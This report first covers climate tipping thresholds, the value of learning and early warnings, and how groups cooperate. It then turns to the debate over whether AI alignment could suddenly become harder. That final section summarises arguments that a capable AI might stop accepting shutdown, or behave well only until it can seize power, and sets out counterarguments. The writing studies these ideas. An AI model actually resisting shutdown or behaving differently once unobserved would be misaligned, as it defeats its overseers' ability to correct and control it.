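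If the news comes later still, staying below the threshold until it arrives costs too much, so the planner crosses the threshold whatever the news is. Information still has some value, because the planner can adjust savings to the size of the loss, but it no longer justifies cutting emissions in advance.

The middle period is the anticipation window, when information must arrive for the anticipation effect to be large. In the main case, the window lasts at most a decade and closes around 2040, though its exact start and end are uncertain because the model moves in five-year steps. Inside the window, preparation can account for about 95% of the value of information, because a planner who hadn't prepared would learn that the threshold was harmful too late to avoid it at a reasonable cost.

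The later the planner learns, the more it has to cut emissions in advance and the more those cuts cost. At the edge of the window, the planner is indifferent between making large early cuts and giving up. A large change in today's best policy can therefore bring almost no gain.

### How fast emissions can fall

The window is narrow partly because emissions in MIND can change quickly. A planner who can cut fast can wait longer for news.

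Suppose the world can emit 25 more years' worth of CO2, at today's rate, before it crosses a threshold. If emissions can fall by at most 10% a year, the decline itself emits about ten years' worth, so news of the threshold must arrive within 15 years for the world to avoid crossing it. If emissions can fall by only 5% a year, the decline emits about 20 years' worth, and the news must arrive within five years. At 4% a year, the decline emits about 25 years' worth, so the cuts have to start today.

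Emitting less now postpones these deadlines. If the world cuts emissions by a fifth today, the budget lasts about 31 years at the new rate, and both deadlines come about six years later. This extends the 15-year deadline by less than half but more than doubles the five-year one, so early cuts are most useful when later cuts are slow.

Lorenz and his co-authors tested this by capping the yearly change in emissions at 50%, 5% or 2%, to represent political and social barriers that the model leaves out. As the cap tightened, the window moved closer to the present and became considerably wider. With a cap below 1%, however, the effect disappeared, because the planner could delay crossing the threshold but no longer avoid it.

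The effect also disappeared when the planner lost most of its access to renewable energy. The remaining ways to cut emissions, such as using less energy, were too expensive to be worth doing in advance. An anticipation effect therefore occurs only if later cuts are slow or costly enough to make preparation useful, but not so slow or costly that avoiding the threshold is hopeless.

Other changes mattered less. A higher threshold moved the window later because the world takes longer to reach it. A more harmful threshold increased both the value of information and the value of preparing for it.

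### How far the result reaches

From these runs, Lorenz and his co-authors conclude that anticipating uncertain thresholds can be an important argument for lower emissions, but not for higher ones. Their results don't fully support the second part of that claim. At a threshold of 2.75 °C, which the planner avoids crossing even without learning, expecting to learn raises emissions before the information arrives. The gain is smaller than for a lower threshold, but preparation still accounts for an important share of the value of information.

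They also say that the conclusion applies when the position of the threshold is uncertain, but their planner always knows its position. If the threshold might lie at any of several temperatures, each one sets a different deadline, and news on a given date may come too late for some and earlier than needed for others. The window might then be wider, but the effect on any one date smaller. They suggest studying uncertain positions next, along with partly reversible thresholds and information that arrives gradually.

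### When uncertainty lowers abatement

An earlier paper, *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth* (Keller, Bolker and Bradford, 2004), combined learning with a possible collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation in a model of optimal economic growth. The planner is uncertain about both the damage from a collapse and the CO2 level that would trigger it, which depends on climate sensitivity.

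They found that large emissions cuts may be justified to avoid or delay even a small irreversible loss, including when the planner accounts for future learning. Lorenz and his co-authors report that the same study also found that anticipating learning about such a threshold changes emissions significantly.

However, Keller and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the damage and about the trigger can reduce the best near-term abatement. This can happen even without learning. Suppose that staying below a known threshold costs 8 and crossing it does damage of 18, so the planner pays the 8. Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be half a degree lower, where staying below it would cost 20, or half a degree higher, where it would cost 3. Complete safety costs 20, while paying 3 and accepting an even chance of the damage costs 3 + 9 = 12 on average. The planner therefore spends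 3 on abatement instead of 8.

If the damage were 40, the planner would pay 20 for complete safety, because paying 3 and taking the risk would cost 23 on average. Uncertainty about the threshold would then raise abatement instead of lowering it. Lemoine and Traeger's results depend on the prior in a similar way.

This effect concerns risk, not the expectation of learning. A planner who is uncertain where the threshold lies might cut emissions less than one who knows, but still cut more if told that research will locate it. In the example with damage of 18, a planner who will learn where the threshold lies before having to commit can spend 3 if it is high and accept the damage if it is low. Whether early cuts are worth making to improve on this outcome depends on the four premises.

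### Buying time for research

Abatement can also affect whether information arrives before the crossing. The research date is fixed in the worked example, but if research advances at its own pace, slower warming leaves more years for research before the world reaches a given temperature. Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger (2008), in *Managing the risks of climate thresholds*, argue that even a modest slowdown could make a confident and timely prediction of a crossing more likely. They add that slower warming might make the signal harder to detect.

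Research that relies on observing warming as it happens therefore has a drawback that research on ancient climates or ice physics does not. Lemoine and Rudik's planner faces the same trade-off. Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger propose that governments set long-term limits on warming, revise them predictably as knowledge improves, and treat near-term emissions cuts as a hedge that keeps those limits achievable.

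### Learning under a fixed target

Some studies find a large anticipation effect without modelling a threshold because they require the planner to meet a fixed temperature target. For example, a 2008 study by Mort Webster and colleagues found that expecting to learn about climate sensitivity led to much stronger early cuts under a strict target. Such a target works like a threshold with unlimited damage because the planner must meet it whatever the cost. If sensitivity turns out to be high, late cuts become extremely expensive, so it is better to start early.

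Schmidt, Lorenz, Held and Kriegler object to treating a target in this way. A planner who doesn't know climate sensitivity can guarantee only a probability of staying below a given temperature. Suppose the target is a two-thirds chance of staying below 2 °C. Before learning, the planner can meet it with a plan that would exceed 2 °C if sensitivity falls in the worst third of cases. If the planner then learns that sensitivity is in that third, meeting the target would require much sharper cuts and may be impossible.

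Such a planner might even pay to avoid learning. Lorenz et al. see this as a sign that the rule is a poor guide to decisions, and they propose weighing the cost of cuts against the risk of exceeding the target. For the same reason, they measure the anticipation effect with a model that weighs costs against damage. Large anticipation effects under fixed targets are therefore weak evidence that a planner who weighs costs against damage would cut emissions early.

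### The lack of later tests

Few later studies seem to isolate the anticipation effect for a climate threshold, and perhaps none do so for a threshold at an unknown temperature. The three-threshold model of Lemoine and Traeger (2014), like its predecessor, has no run with learning switched off.

Recent work more often measures the effect of uncertainty. A 2026 study with Gasser as corresponding author compares two ways of designing climate policy. The first plans for a single predicted climate and checks the risks afterwards, while the second accounts for uncertainty about the climate from the start. Policies designed the second way typically reach net-zero CO2 emissions a decade earlier and can require up to twice the near-term carbon price. This supports planning with risk in mind, but it doesn't show how expecting better information would change the plan.

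According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be optimal when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is worth more when learning is slow and tipping is fast. The second case is mainly a response to risk rather than to expected learning, since a planner who learns slowly can expect little new information to prepare for. The same text cites Cai and Lontzek's 2019 study as evidence that the irreversibility of emissions typically outweighs the value of waiting. But the planner in the DSICE models never learns about the danger of tipping, so the high carbon taxes in those models can't show whether irreversibility outweighs the value of waiting.

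## Warning signals before a threshold and how groups respond to them

Expecting to learn about a threshold justifies earlier emissions cuts only if the information arrives before the world crosses it, and in Lorenz's model only if it arrives within a window of about a decade. Research might narrow the range of warming in which a threshold could lie, and monitoring might detect signs that a particular ice sheet or ocean current is close to tipping. So far neither has produced a temperature or a date that planners could rely on.

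### How wide the ranges are

In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and gave a best estimate and a range for each system's threshold.

| System | Best estimate of the threshold | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8 to 3.0 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0 to 3.0 °C |
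| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 1.0 to 2.0 °C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 2.0 to 6.0 °C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C | 1.4 to 8.0 °C |

The world is about 1.4 °C warmer than before industrialisation, so it has passed the lower end of the first three ranges. If Greenland's threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, there would be a 27% chance that the world had already crossed it. If it had, nobody would have noticed, as in Liski and Salanié's model of delayed catastrophes.

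Research has been slow to narrow these ranges. In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues put the limit for preserving the large polar ice sheets at between 350 and 550 parts per million of CO2. If a doubling of CO2 eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, that corresponds to about 1.0 to 2.9 °C of warming. The range for West Antarctica was just as wide in 2022, though the two studies didn't estimate quite the same thing.

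The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* lowered the central estimate of the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs to 1.2 °C of warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C, and concluded that these reefs are already passing it. This better estimate came only after the world had warmed past 1.2 °C. Reefs also show damage within years, so scientists can detect tipping sooner in reefs than in an ice sheet.

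### How a system signals that it is close

A stable system returns to its usual state after a disturbance, such as an unusually cold winter or a pulse of meltwater. Near a tipping point, the feedbacks that pull it back get weaker, so each recovery takes longer. Scientists call this critical slowing down. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviews early warning methods, many of which are based on this effect.

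The simplest version assumes that a system's departure from normal next year depends on its departure this year:

departure next year = a × departure this year + random shock,

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after a year. If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one year, and the variance of the departures is 1/(1 − a²), or 1.3, times the variance of the shocks. If a rises to 0.9, it takes 6.6 years for half of a disturbance to disappear, and the variance is 5.3 times that of the shocks. At a = 1, nothing pulls the system back. Fluctuations should therefore grow larger and last longer as the system approaches tipping, and a scientist with a long enough record can check whether they do.

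A rise in the autocorrelation, a, suggests that the system is losing stability, but it doesn't show when the system will tip. Suppose a rose from 0.5 to 0.7 over the past century. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will reach 1, where the system tips, in 150 years. But with fifty annual measurements, an estimate of a is typically off by about 0.1. If the true rise was 0.3, tipping is 100 years away, and if it was 0.1, tipping is 300 years away. All of these estimates assume that a rises in a straight line.

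The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools and sinks. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 to predict that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested such predictions in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). They varied the assumptions about how the circulation tips, the temperature data used to estimate its strength, and the methods for filling gaps in old records. The predicted collapse date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

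Such a range is useless to a planner who needs an answer within a decade or two, but it is not evidence that the circulation is safe. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) examine how a warning can also be harder to extrapolate when one tipping system drives another. The second system may then change faster than its past behaviour suggests.

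According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, evidence for critical slowing down is strongest in shallow lakes, which tip as pollution gradually builds up. In coral reefs, the classical signals are weak and inconsistent, probably because sudden shocks such as heatwaves cause much of the damage.

Some monitoring detects that a threshold has been crossed only after the fact. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* describes how a rapid acceleration in sea-level rise could indicate that the climate has passed a tipping point. This signal would help a country decide how high to build its dikes, but it would come too late to justify cutting emissions before the threshold was crossed.

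### When the climate changes too fast for the usual signals

Warning signals based on critical slowing down rely on outside conditions changing slowly compared with the system's own response. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, tested warning signals for the Atlantic circulation without that condition. Their model divides the ocean into a few large boxes of water and tracks how salty each one is. Fresh water, such as meltwater, makes the northern box less salty, so its water sinks less readily and the circulation weakens.

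In the experiments, the flow of added fresh water rises for 100 years, stays at its peak for several centuries and then falls to zero over 200 years. The peak is below the level at which a slow increase would make the circulation collapse. The circulation survives a 300-year peak but collapses if the peak lasts 400 years.

Learning by safe passage treats any level reached without tipping as safe from then on, but in this model of the Atlantic, a level that seemed safe for three centuries can still cause a collapse if it lasts a century longer. A system may also survive a short overshoot of its threshold. Ritchie and colleagues cite a rule that, for slow systems close to the threshold, doubling the time spent past it cuts the overshoot the system can survive to a quarter.

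They then added random variation to the model, so that some runs with a 300-year peak collapsed and others did not. They took 100 of each and tested how early different indicators could tell them apart. An indicator's score can be read as the chance that it ranks a random collapsing run as more dangerous than a random surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

The speed of recovery, the usual warning signal, scored about 0.5 throughout and fell below that once the flow of fresh water had returned to zero. An observer who used it to catch at least 95% of the collapses would usually have raised a false alarm for more than 80% of the runs that did not collapse.

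The geometric indicator instead uses a plan for future fresh water. Running the model backwards from the end of the plan gives a boundary between states that will lead to collapse and states that will recover, and the indicator is the current state's distance from that boundary. It had no skill during the first 100 years, while the flow was rising, but it improved during the peak and was nearly perfect by year 400, when the flow began to fall. The flow would keep falling for another two centuries, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest that such a warning could show that the planned reversal is too slow.

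The saltiness of the northern box worked almost as well as the geometric indicator, but only if the observer knew the best cutoff for each date. With a fixed cutoff, it did much worse. The geometric indicator has a natural cutoff of zero, which stayed close to the best cutoff.

These results are encouraging in principle, but the observer in the test knew the model's equations and the whole future flow of fresh water. In the real Atlantic, that flow depends partly on how much people emit, which is the decision the warning should inform. The indicator is therefore better suited to checking whether a given plan would cause a collapse than to locating a threshold. It also had no skill in the early decades, when a planner would have to decide whether to abate in advance.

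### What a warning is worth to a planner

*Balancing the Risk of Tipping* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2024) models how a planner should use a warning system. The system sends a warning when an indicator, which rises as the tipping point gets closer, exceeds a trigger value. The University of Augsburg's page *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions* explains the model with a fishery, where a scientific agency monitors the fish and managers decide how much to catch. A lower trigger value produces more false alarms but fewer missed warnings.

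An earlier version of *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (2025) found that a planner with a warning system acts more cautiously at first but takes more risk later if no warning comes. The published version emphasises the second effect and describes a tension between knowing more about where the tipping point is and being more likely to cross it.

A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. The world has warmed by 2.0 °C, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from there to 4.0 °C. Warming by another half degree brings a gain of 2 and a 25% chance of crossing the threshold. If the threshold lies within that half degree, a warning system detects it 80% of the time, and the system never gives a false alarm. If it gives no warning, the chance of crossing falls from 25% to about 6%.

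| Loss from tipping | Without a warning system | With a warning system | Value of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Warms (25% chance of tipping) | Warms if no warning comes (5% overall) | 0.8 |
| 18 | Stays at 2.0 °C (no chance) | Warms if no warning comes (5% overall) | 0.7 |
| 40 | Stays at 2.0 °C (no chance) | Stays at 2.0 °C (no chance) | 0 |

In the second row, the system makes the planner better off on average but also makes tipping more likely, because the absence of a warning lowers the perceived risk enough to make warming worthwhile. In the third row, even a 6% chance of tipping is too high to justify warming, so the system has no value. Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning systems*, likewise find that the value and best design of a warning system depend on the possible damage and the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

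The same example suggests why a planner with a warning system would start more cautiously. Suppose the planner intends to reach 3.0 °C unless a warning comes. Without a warning system, the chance of crossing the threshold is 50%, whether the planner takes one step or two. With the system, the chance falls to 30% for a single step, because the system at 2.0 °C can't detect a threshold above 2.5 °C. It falls to 10% for two half-degree steps, because the planner can check again at 2.5 °C.

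A warning arrives before the crossing, so a planner who expects one has a reason to move slowly enough to receive it. In Johari and Schmit's newsletter problem, by contrast, starting low had no advantage because the site learned a reader's limit only by exceeding it. The early caution that Diekert and colleagues find is therefore close to an anticipation effect for a threshold at an unknown level, although it depends on the quality of the signal and their model is about managing ecosystems in general.

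### Why a group needs a precise threshold

The planner in these models decides for the whole world, but real emissions depend on many governments, each of which pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. In a 2012 laboratory experiment, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether fear of a threshold can overcome this problem. Groups cooperated when they knew where the threshold was, even if they were uncertain how much harm crossing it would do, but cooperation collapsed when the location was uncertain.

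*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a 2014 experiment that varied the amount of uncertainty. Ten players could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

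An additional expensive chip costs a player €1, and its return depends on how much it reduces the chance of the €15 loss. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip reduces that chance by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip also pays the buyer €0.05, for a total return of €0.20.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
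|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Players cooperated only when a chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. Even in the widest range, an expensive chip was worth €2 to the group because all ten players benefited. A single planner would therefore have bought every chip, but each player had a reason to buy only the cheap ones.

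When the range was 145 to 155, fewer than half the groups succeeded even though buying was worthwhile. A chip is useful only if the other players bring the total close to the threshold, so a player who expects them to fall short has no reason to buy.

Information is therefore worth more to a group than to a single planner in one respect, because it can make everybody want to contribute when otherwise nobody would. But the information has to be very precise. In this experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 had no effect on success. None of the temperature ranges from Armstrong McKay and colleagues comes close to the precision needed.

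### What happens when the warning comes halfway through

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, each group made one decision under a fixed amount of uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues gave groups a warning in the middle of a longer game. Each of the six players in a group had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, the players lost 90% of what they had left. The 240 participants formed ten groups in each of four treatments.

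One set of groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others were told that it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Before round 6, some of these received an unexpected announcement that narrowed the range to $84–$156 or to $108–$132. The share of groups that contributed at least $120 was:

- 90% with a known threshold
- 30% with the wide range throughout
- 40% after the less precise warning
- 70% after the more precise warning

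Players clearly contributed more after the precise warning. The rise in success from 30% to 70% is less certain, because a difference of that size could have arisen by chance with only ten groups per treatment.

The warning in that experiment confirmed the threshold that the players had expected on average. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) tested a warning that also showed that avoiding the loss would cost more than expected. Its 750 participants played in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six treatments. Each player had 40 tokens and could contribute up to four per round for ten rounds.

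| What the groups were told about the threshold | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | not compared |
| 50 to 150 | 80% | not compared |
| Exactly 150 | nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | about 90% | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

Hurlstone and colleagues tentatively compare the 100-token threshold to the goal of staying below 2 °C and the 150-token threshold to the goal of 1.5 °C. If the comparison holds, a precise warning that the danger is closer than expected might help countries stay below 2 °C, but most would still miss 1.5 °C. The warned groups met the 150-token threshold no more reliably than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start.

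The warning came when groups had contributed about half of the roughly 100 tokens they were aiming for. The five players in a group could contribute at most 100 more in the last five rounds. A group with 55 tokens at the halfway point needed 95 of those 100, so almost everyone had to give the maximum every round. Climate planners would be in a similar position if, after weak early abatement, they learned that the threshold was close.

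Groups that knew about the higher threshold from the beginning also found it hard to reach. If each player gives 30 tokens, the group reaches 150 and each keeps 10. A player who gives nothing and suffers the loss keeps 4. With a threshold of 100, players who contribute equally each keep 20, so cooperation has a much larger reward.

The players in both experiments didn't know that a warning would come, so the results show how groups respond to unexpected news. The experiments give no evidence on whether groups that expect a warning would contribute more at the start, to keep a high threshold within reach, or less, because they prefer to wait. Comparing groups that do and don't expect a warning would test for the group equivalent of the anticipation effect. The stakes were also small, with one token worth £0.50 in the later experiment, and the players were strangers with no way to punish those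 who gave less.

Hurlstone and colleagues point out that precise warnings may be possible only when the climate is already very close to tipping, so a warning as precise as a group needs might come too late to act on. They suggest adding rewards, penalties or effects on reputation, and asking countries to submit new pledges whenever a warning arrives. In their experiment, what groups proposed and pledged after the halfway point predicted their contributions, but their initial pledges did not.

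### Countries that can leave

The laboratory groups had fixed members, but a government can leave an agreement. Yongyang Cai and three co-authors study this in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2026). Their model divides the world into twelve regions, each of which gains from its own emissions and suffers from warming. Regions that join a coalition choose their emissions to maximise their combined welfare, while each region outside maximises only its own. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

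Tipping is a chance event, as in DSICE. It cannot happen below 2 °C of warming, and its yearly probability rises by 0.7 percentage points for each degree above that. In the main case, tipping doubles the damage from warming.

If all twelve regions belong to the coalition, they cut emissions sharply as soon as tipping becomes possible, as a single planner would. But when regions can choose whether to join, the threat of tipping shrinks the stable coalition and raises global emissions. The members' larger cuts protect everyone, so a region that leaves can emit more and still benefit from them.

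In the main simulation, India leaves when the world reaches 2 °C around 2046, and a group of other Asian countries leaves after a tipping event that the modellers place in 2060. The United States, the EU, Japan and other high-income regions stay throughout. Making tipping more harmful leads to larger cuts at first, but some regions then leave earlier, which partly offsets the extra cuts.

This seems to conflict with laboratory evidence that groups contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. One probable reason is that the laboratory players started from individual decisions, whereas the coalition's members already act together and have more cooperation to lose. The danger also differs. In the model, no amount of abatement by one region makes the world safe, because each extra bit of warming only slightly raises the odds of tipping. This resembles the widest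 threshold range in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where a player's own contribution made too little difference to be worth its cost.

The regions in this model know the odds of tipping and never learn more, so the model can't show how a coalition would respond to a warning. It also leaves out clean technology, which could make staying in the coalition cheaper. Its results are about whether governments would be willing to take the precautions a planner would choose.

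Cai and colleagues compare two ways to keep regions in the coalition. One gives members extra benefits, such as shared technology and lower tariffs, and the other imposes sanctions on outsiders. Sanctions reduce emissions more, but extra benefits leave the world better off overall. With either approach, the incentive needed to keep all twelve regions in the coalition jumps when tipping becomes possible and again when it happens. Coalitions are also larger in the long run if members share their gains in proportion to what each contributes.

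## Claims that AI alignment becomes suddenly harder

Physics gives climate planners good reason to think that tipping thresholds exist. There is no comparable theory for AI alignment, and researchers disagree about whether it has a threshold at all. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Its difficulty, the amount and kind of work alignment takes, might rise steadily as systems become more capable. More alarmingly, it might jump, so that methods that worked on one system fail on a more capable one and the developers get no second chance.

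### Four claims that often come together

The argument for a dangerous jump usually combines four claims:

- Capabilities jump. An AI system suddenly gets much better in many fields at once, including fields its developers never trained it in.
- Methods stop working. Techniques that kept weaker systems aligned fail past some level of capability.
- Failure is irreversible. Past that level, people can't correct a misaligned system, either because they notice too late or because they can't find a solution in time.
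- There is no warning. Nothing that developers see below the level tells them that their methods will fail above it.

Each claim could be true without the others. Capabilities could jump while alignment methods keep working, or the methods could fail slowly enough for developers to replace them. Methods could also fail abruptly while capabilities rise smoothly, much as a small rise in temperature tipped the Greenland ice sheet in Petrini and colleagues' simulations. So if capabilities have risen smoothly, that is evidence against a jump in capabilities, but not against alignment suddenly becoming harder.

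### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument that alignment will suddenly become harder is Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He expects some team will eventually build an AI system that can master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, much as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets. He calls this the sharp left turn, and predicts that the system's alignment will fail at the same time.

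His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and so gave humans hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept these desires and invented condoms, rather than starting to eat and have sex in order to leave more descendants. Their behaviour had matched the "goal" of natural selection only while they were unable to do otherwise.

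Soares explains the asymmetry by arguing that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to predict accurately and plan well, just as arithmetic works the same way whatever one is counting. These lessons reinforce each other, so capabilities spread to new fields. But planning well is useful for almost any goal, so the same lessons don't push a system towards the goal its developers wanted. They may even push against some of the developers' constraints. For example, developers may train a system to accept being shut down, but a system that is shut down will achieve less of almost any goal.

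He imagines a company that trains its AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions, let their operators switch them off and give correct answers to moral questions, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn, in which its skills carry over to the outside world but its acceptance of shutdown does not.

Good results before the turn would therefore not reassure Soares. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make a more intelligent chimpanzee any more likely to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of reproduction. He admits that his view is inconvenient to test, because he expects that people have already seen most of the evidence available before the turn. He says a better theory of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems that passed certain levels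 of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say in advance what those levels are.

He says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it. He considers alignment a normal scientific problem that almost nobody is working on directly, and rejects the idea that it is extraordinarily hard. The jump he predicts is thus mainly a change in the kind of work that alignment requires, and developers who had relied on training away visible faults would have made little progress on that work.

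### A test that nobody can run in advance

Soares later made a related argument that doesn't depend on a jump in capabilities. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, divide AI development into a "before" period, when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and an "after" period, when a system would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

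*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, compares this to choosing a dictator. Suppose you want to know whether your co-worker Bob would abuse the power to run a country, so you make him the mock dictator of a town. The townspeople watch him and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers might study the inner workings of a weaker AI system to predict what it would do with real power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this prediction would depend on a theory nobody has tested under the conditions that matter. They compare the theory to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the main hints of a problem were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused to approve a near-light-speed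 mission because of this discrepancy would have been right but seemed unreasonable.

They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but only when the engineers understand the system very well. They think AI researchers don't understand their systems that well.

The argument shows that some difference will always remain between the tests and the real situation, but not that the difference is likely to matter. In a discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To conclude that alignment will probably fail, one also needs a reason to think that a system that behaves well when it can't seize power would behave differently when it can. Yudkowsky and Soares's reason is that being able to seize power changes the system's incentives, but that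 matters only if the system already has goals that conflict with the developers' intentions. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise concludes that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is.

### The case for gradual change

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies to an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments. He agrees that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this last point with the claim that nothing learned before that try can help.

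Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and from failures that do limited harm. He worries that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

He also doubts that alignment will have to carry over from a weak system to a far stronger one in a single step, because developers can keep training and correcting their systems as capabilities rise. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. If someone had bred humans for friendliness, he argues, they would probably be friendly at today's level of ability, though the breeding might stop working at much higher levels.

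Christiano's claim is more about the pace of change than the final difficulty. He writes that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", and that if it is severe and emerges quickly, it would be better to have a clear plan well in advance.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the analogy with evolution. Most animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they learn. Human culture removed this bottleneck. Pope assumes that a brain updates twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning reaches the next generation, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

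In this account, human capabilities took off because an enormous amount of learning had been going to waste. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into training a few large models and don't delete what the models have learned after each small adjustment. A new system therefore has no similar store of unused learning to draw on suddenly.

Pope still thinks that AI capabilities could take off quickly, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they gather their own training data. But he expects alignment methods to keep working after such jumps. The main exception is methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which may need rebuilding when the design changes. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent improvements in capabilities, and expects none of the 88 combinations to cause a catastrophic conflict.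 He proposes testing these combinations but doesn't report any tests.

Pope's critics reply that explaining one case doesn't make the whole history irrelevant. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that few comparisons of any kind would meet such a strict standard. A commenter on Pope's essay adds that humans made a second leap when they formed complex agricultural societies, and that the first appearance of culture doesn't explain this leap.

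Pope's argument makes evolution much weaker evidence for a jump in capabilities. It does less to weaken Soares's point that good reasoning can serve almost any goal, because that point doesn't depend on how fast humans advanced.

### Whether the next system resembles the last

Gradual change is more plausible if developers reach much more capable systems by continuing to do what they do now. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, gives a reason to doubt that they will. Today's models can build up new knowledge only during training or within the limited amount of text they can process at once. A future system might keep learning far beyond those limits. That change might come when someone trains a new model from scratch with a better learning algorithm, and what developers had learned from earlier models might then be a poor guide to the new one.

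The same review sets out the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

A participant in the *A non-review* discussion, who works on alignment, agrees that current lessons might not apply if superintelligence requires a completely different approach. But he thinks this should also make us expect superintelligence later and worry less about the current approach. Even if he is right about the timing, current lessons might still not help whoever eventually develops the new approach.

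### Whether failures would show up first

In the same discussion, the alignment researcher argues that the story about Bob leaves out the many versions of Bob who would come before the dictator. AI systems already do short coding tasks. Later versions will do the work of an intern, then of a senior employee, and perhaps eventually help to run a town or a province. For the final version to fail without warning, all the earlier ones would have to seem perfectly helpful, even though they still make mistakes at everything else. He thinks it is much more likely that failures will get larger with each generation. If disaster does happen, he thinks it will be because developers had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

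He cites a measure by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, and says this length roughly quadruples every year. If a company releases a model every four months at that rate, each model can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the previous one. Faster progress or less frequent releases would make the jumps between models bigger.

Other participants reply that even if progress is continuous, methods must still work on the far side of the gap. Developers may fix every failure they see and still miss one at the last level, where they can't repeat the test. Researchers may also mistake falling failure rates for a solution. One participant wanted developers to nearly eliminate failures on existing safety tests before building more capable models, because methods that don't fully work in easy cases are unlikely to work in hard ones.

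Both sides are partly right about what the evidence can show. A hypothetical observer thinks three views are equally likely. On the first, alignment stays manageable at every level. On the second, it gets gradually harder and the failures are visible. On the third, it gets suddenly harder past some level, with no warning. The chance of mostly good results so far is 90% on the first and third views and 30% on the second.

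| View | Before any evidence | After good results | After visible, growing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment stays manageable | 33% | 43% | 11% |
| It gets gradually harder | 33% | 14% | 78% |
| It gets suddenly harder without warning | 33% | 43% | 11% |

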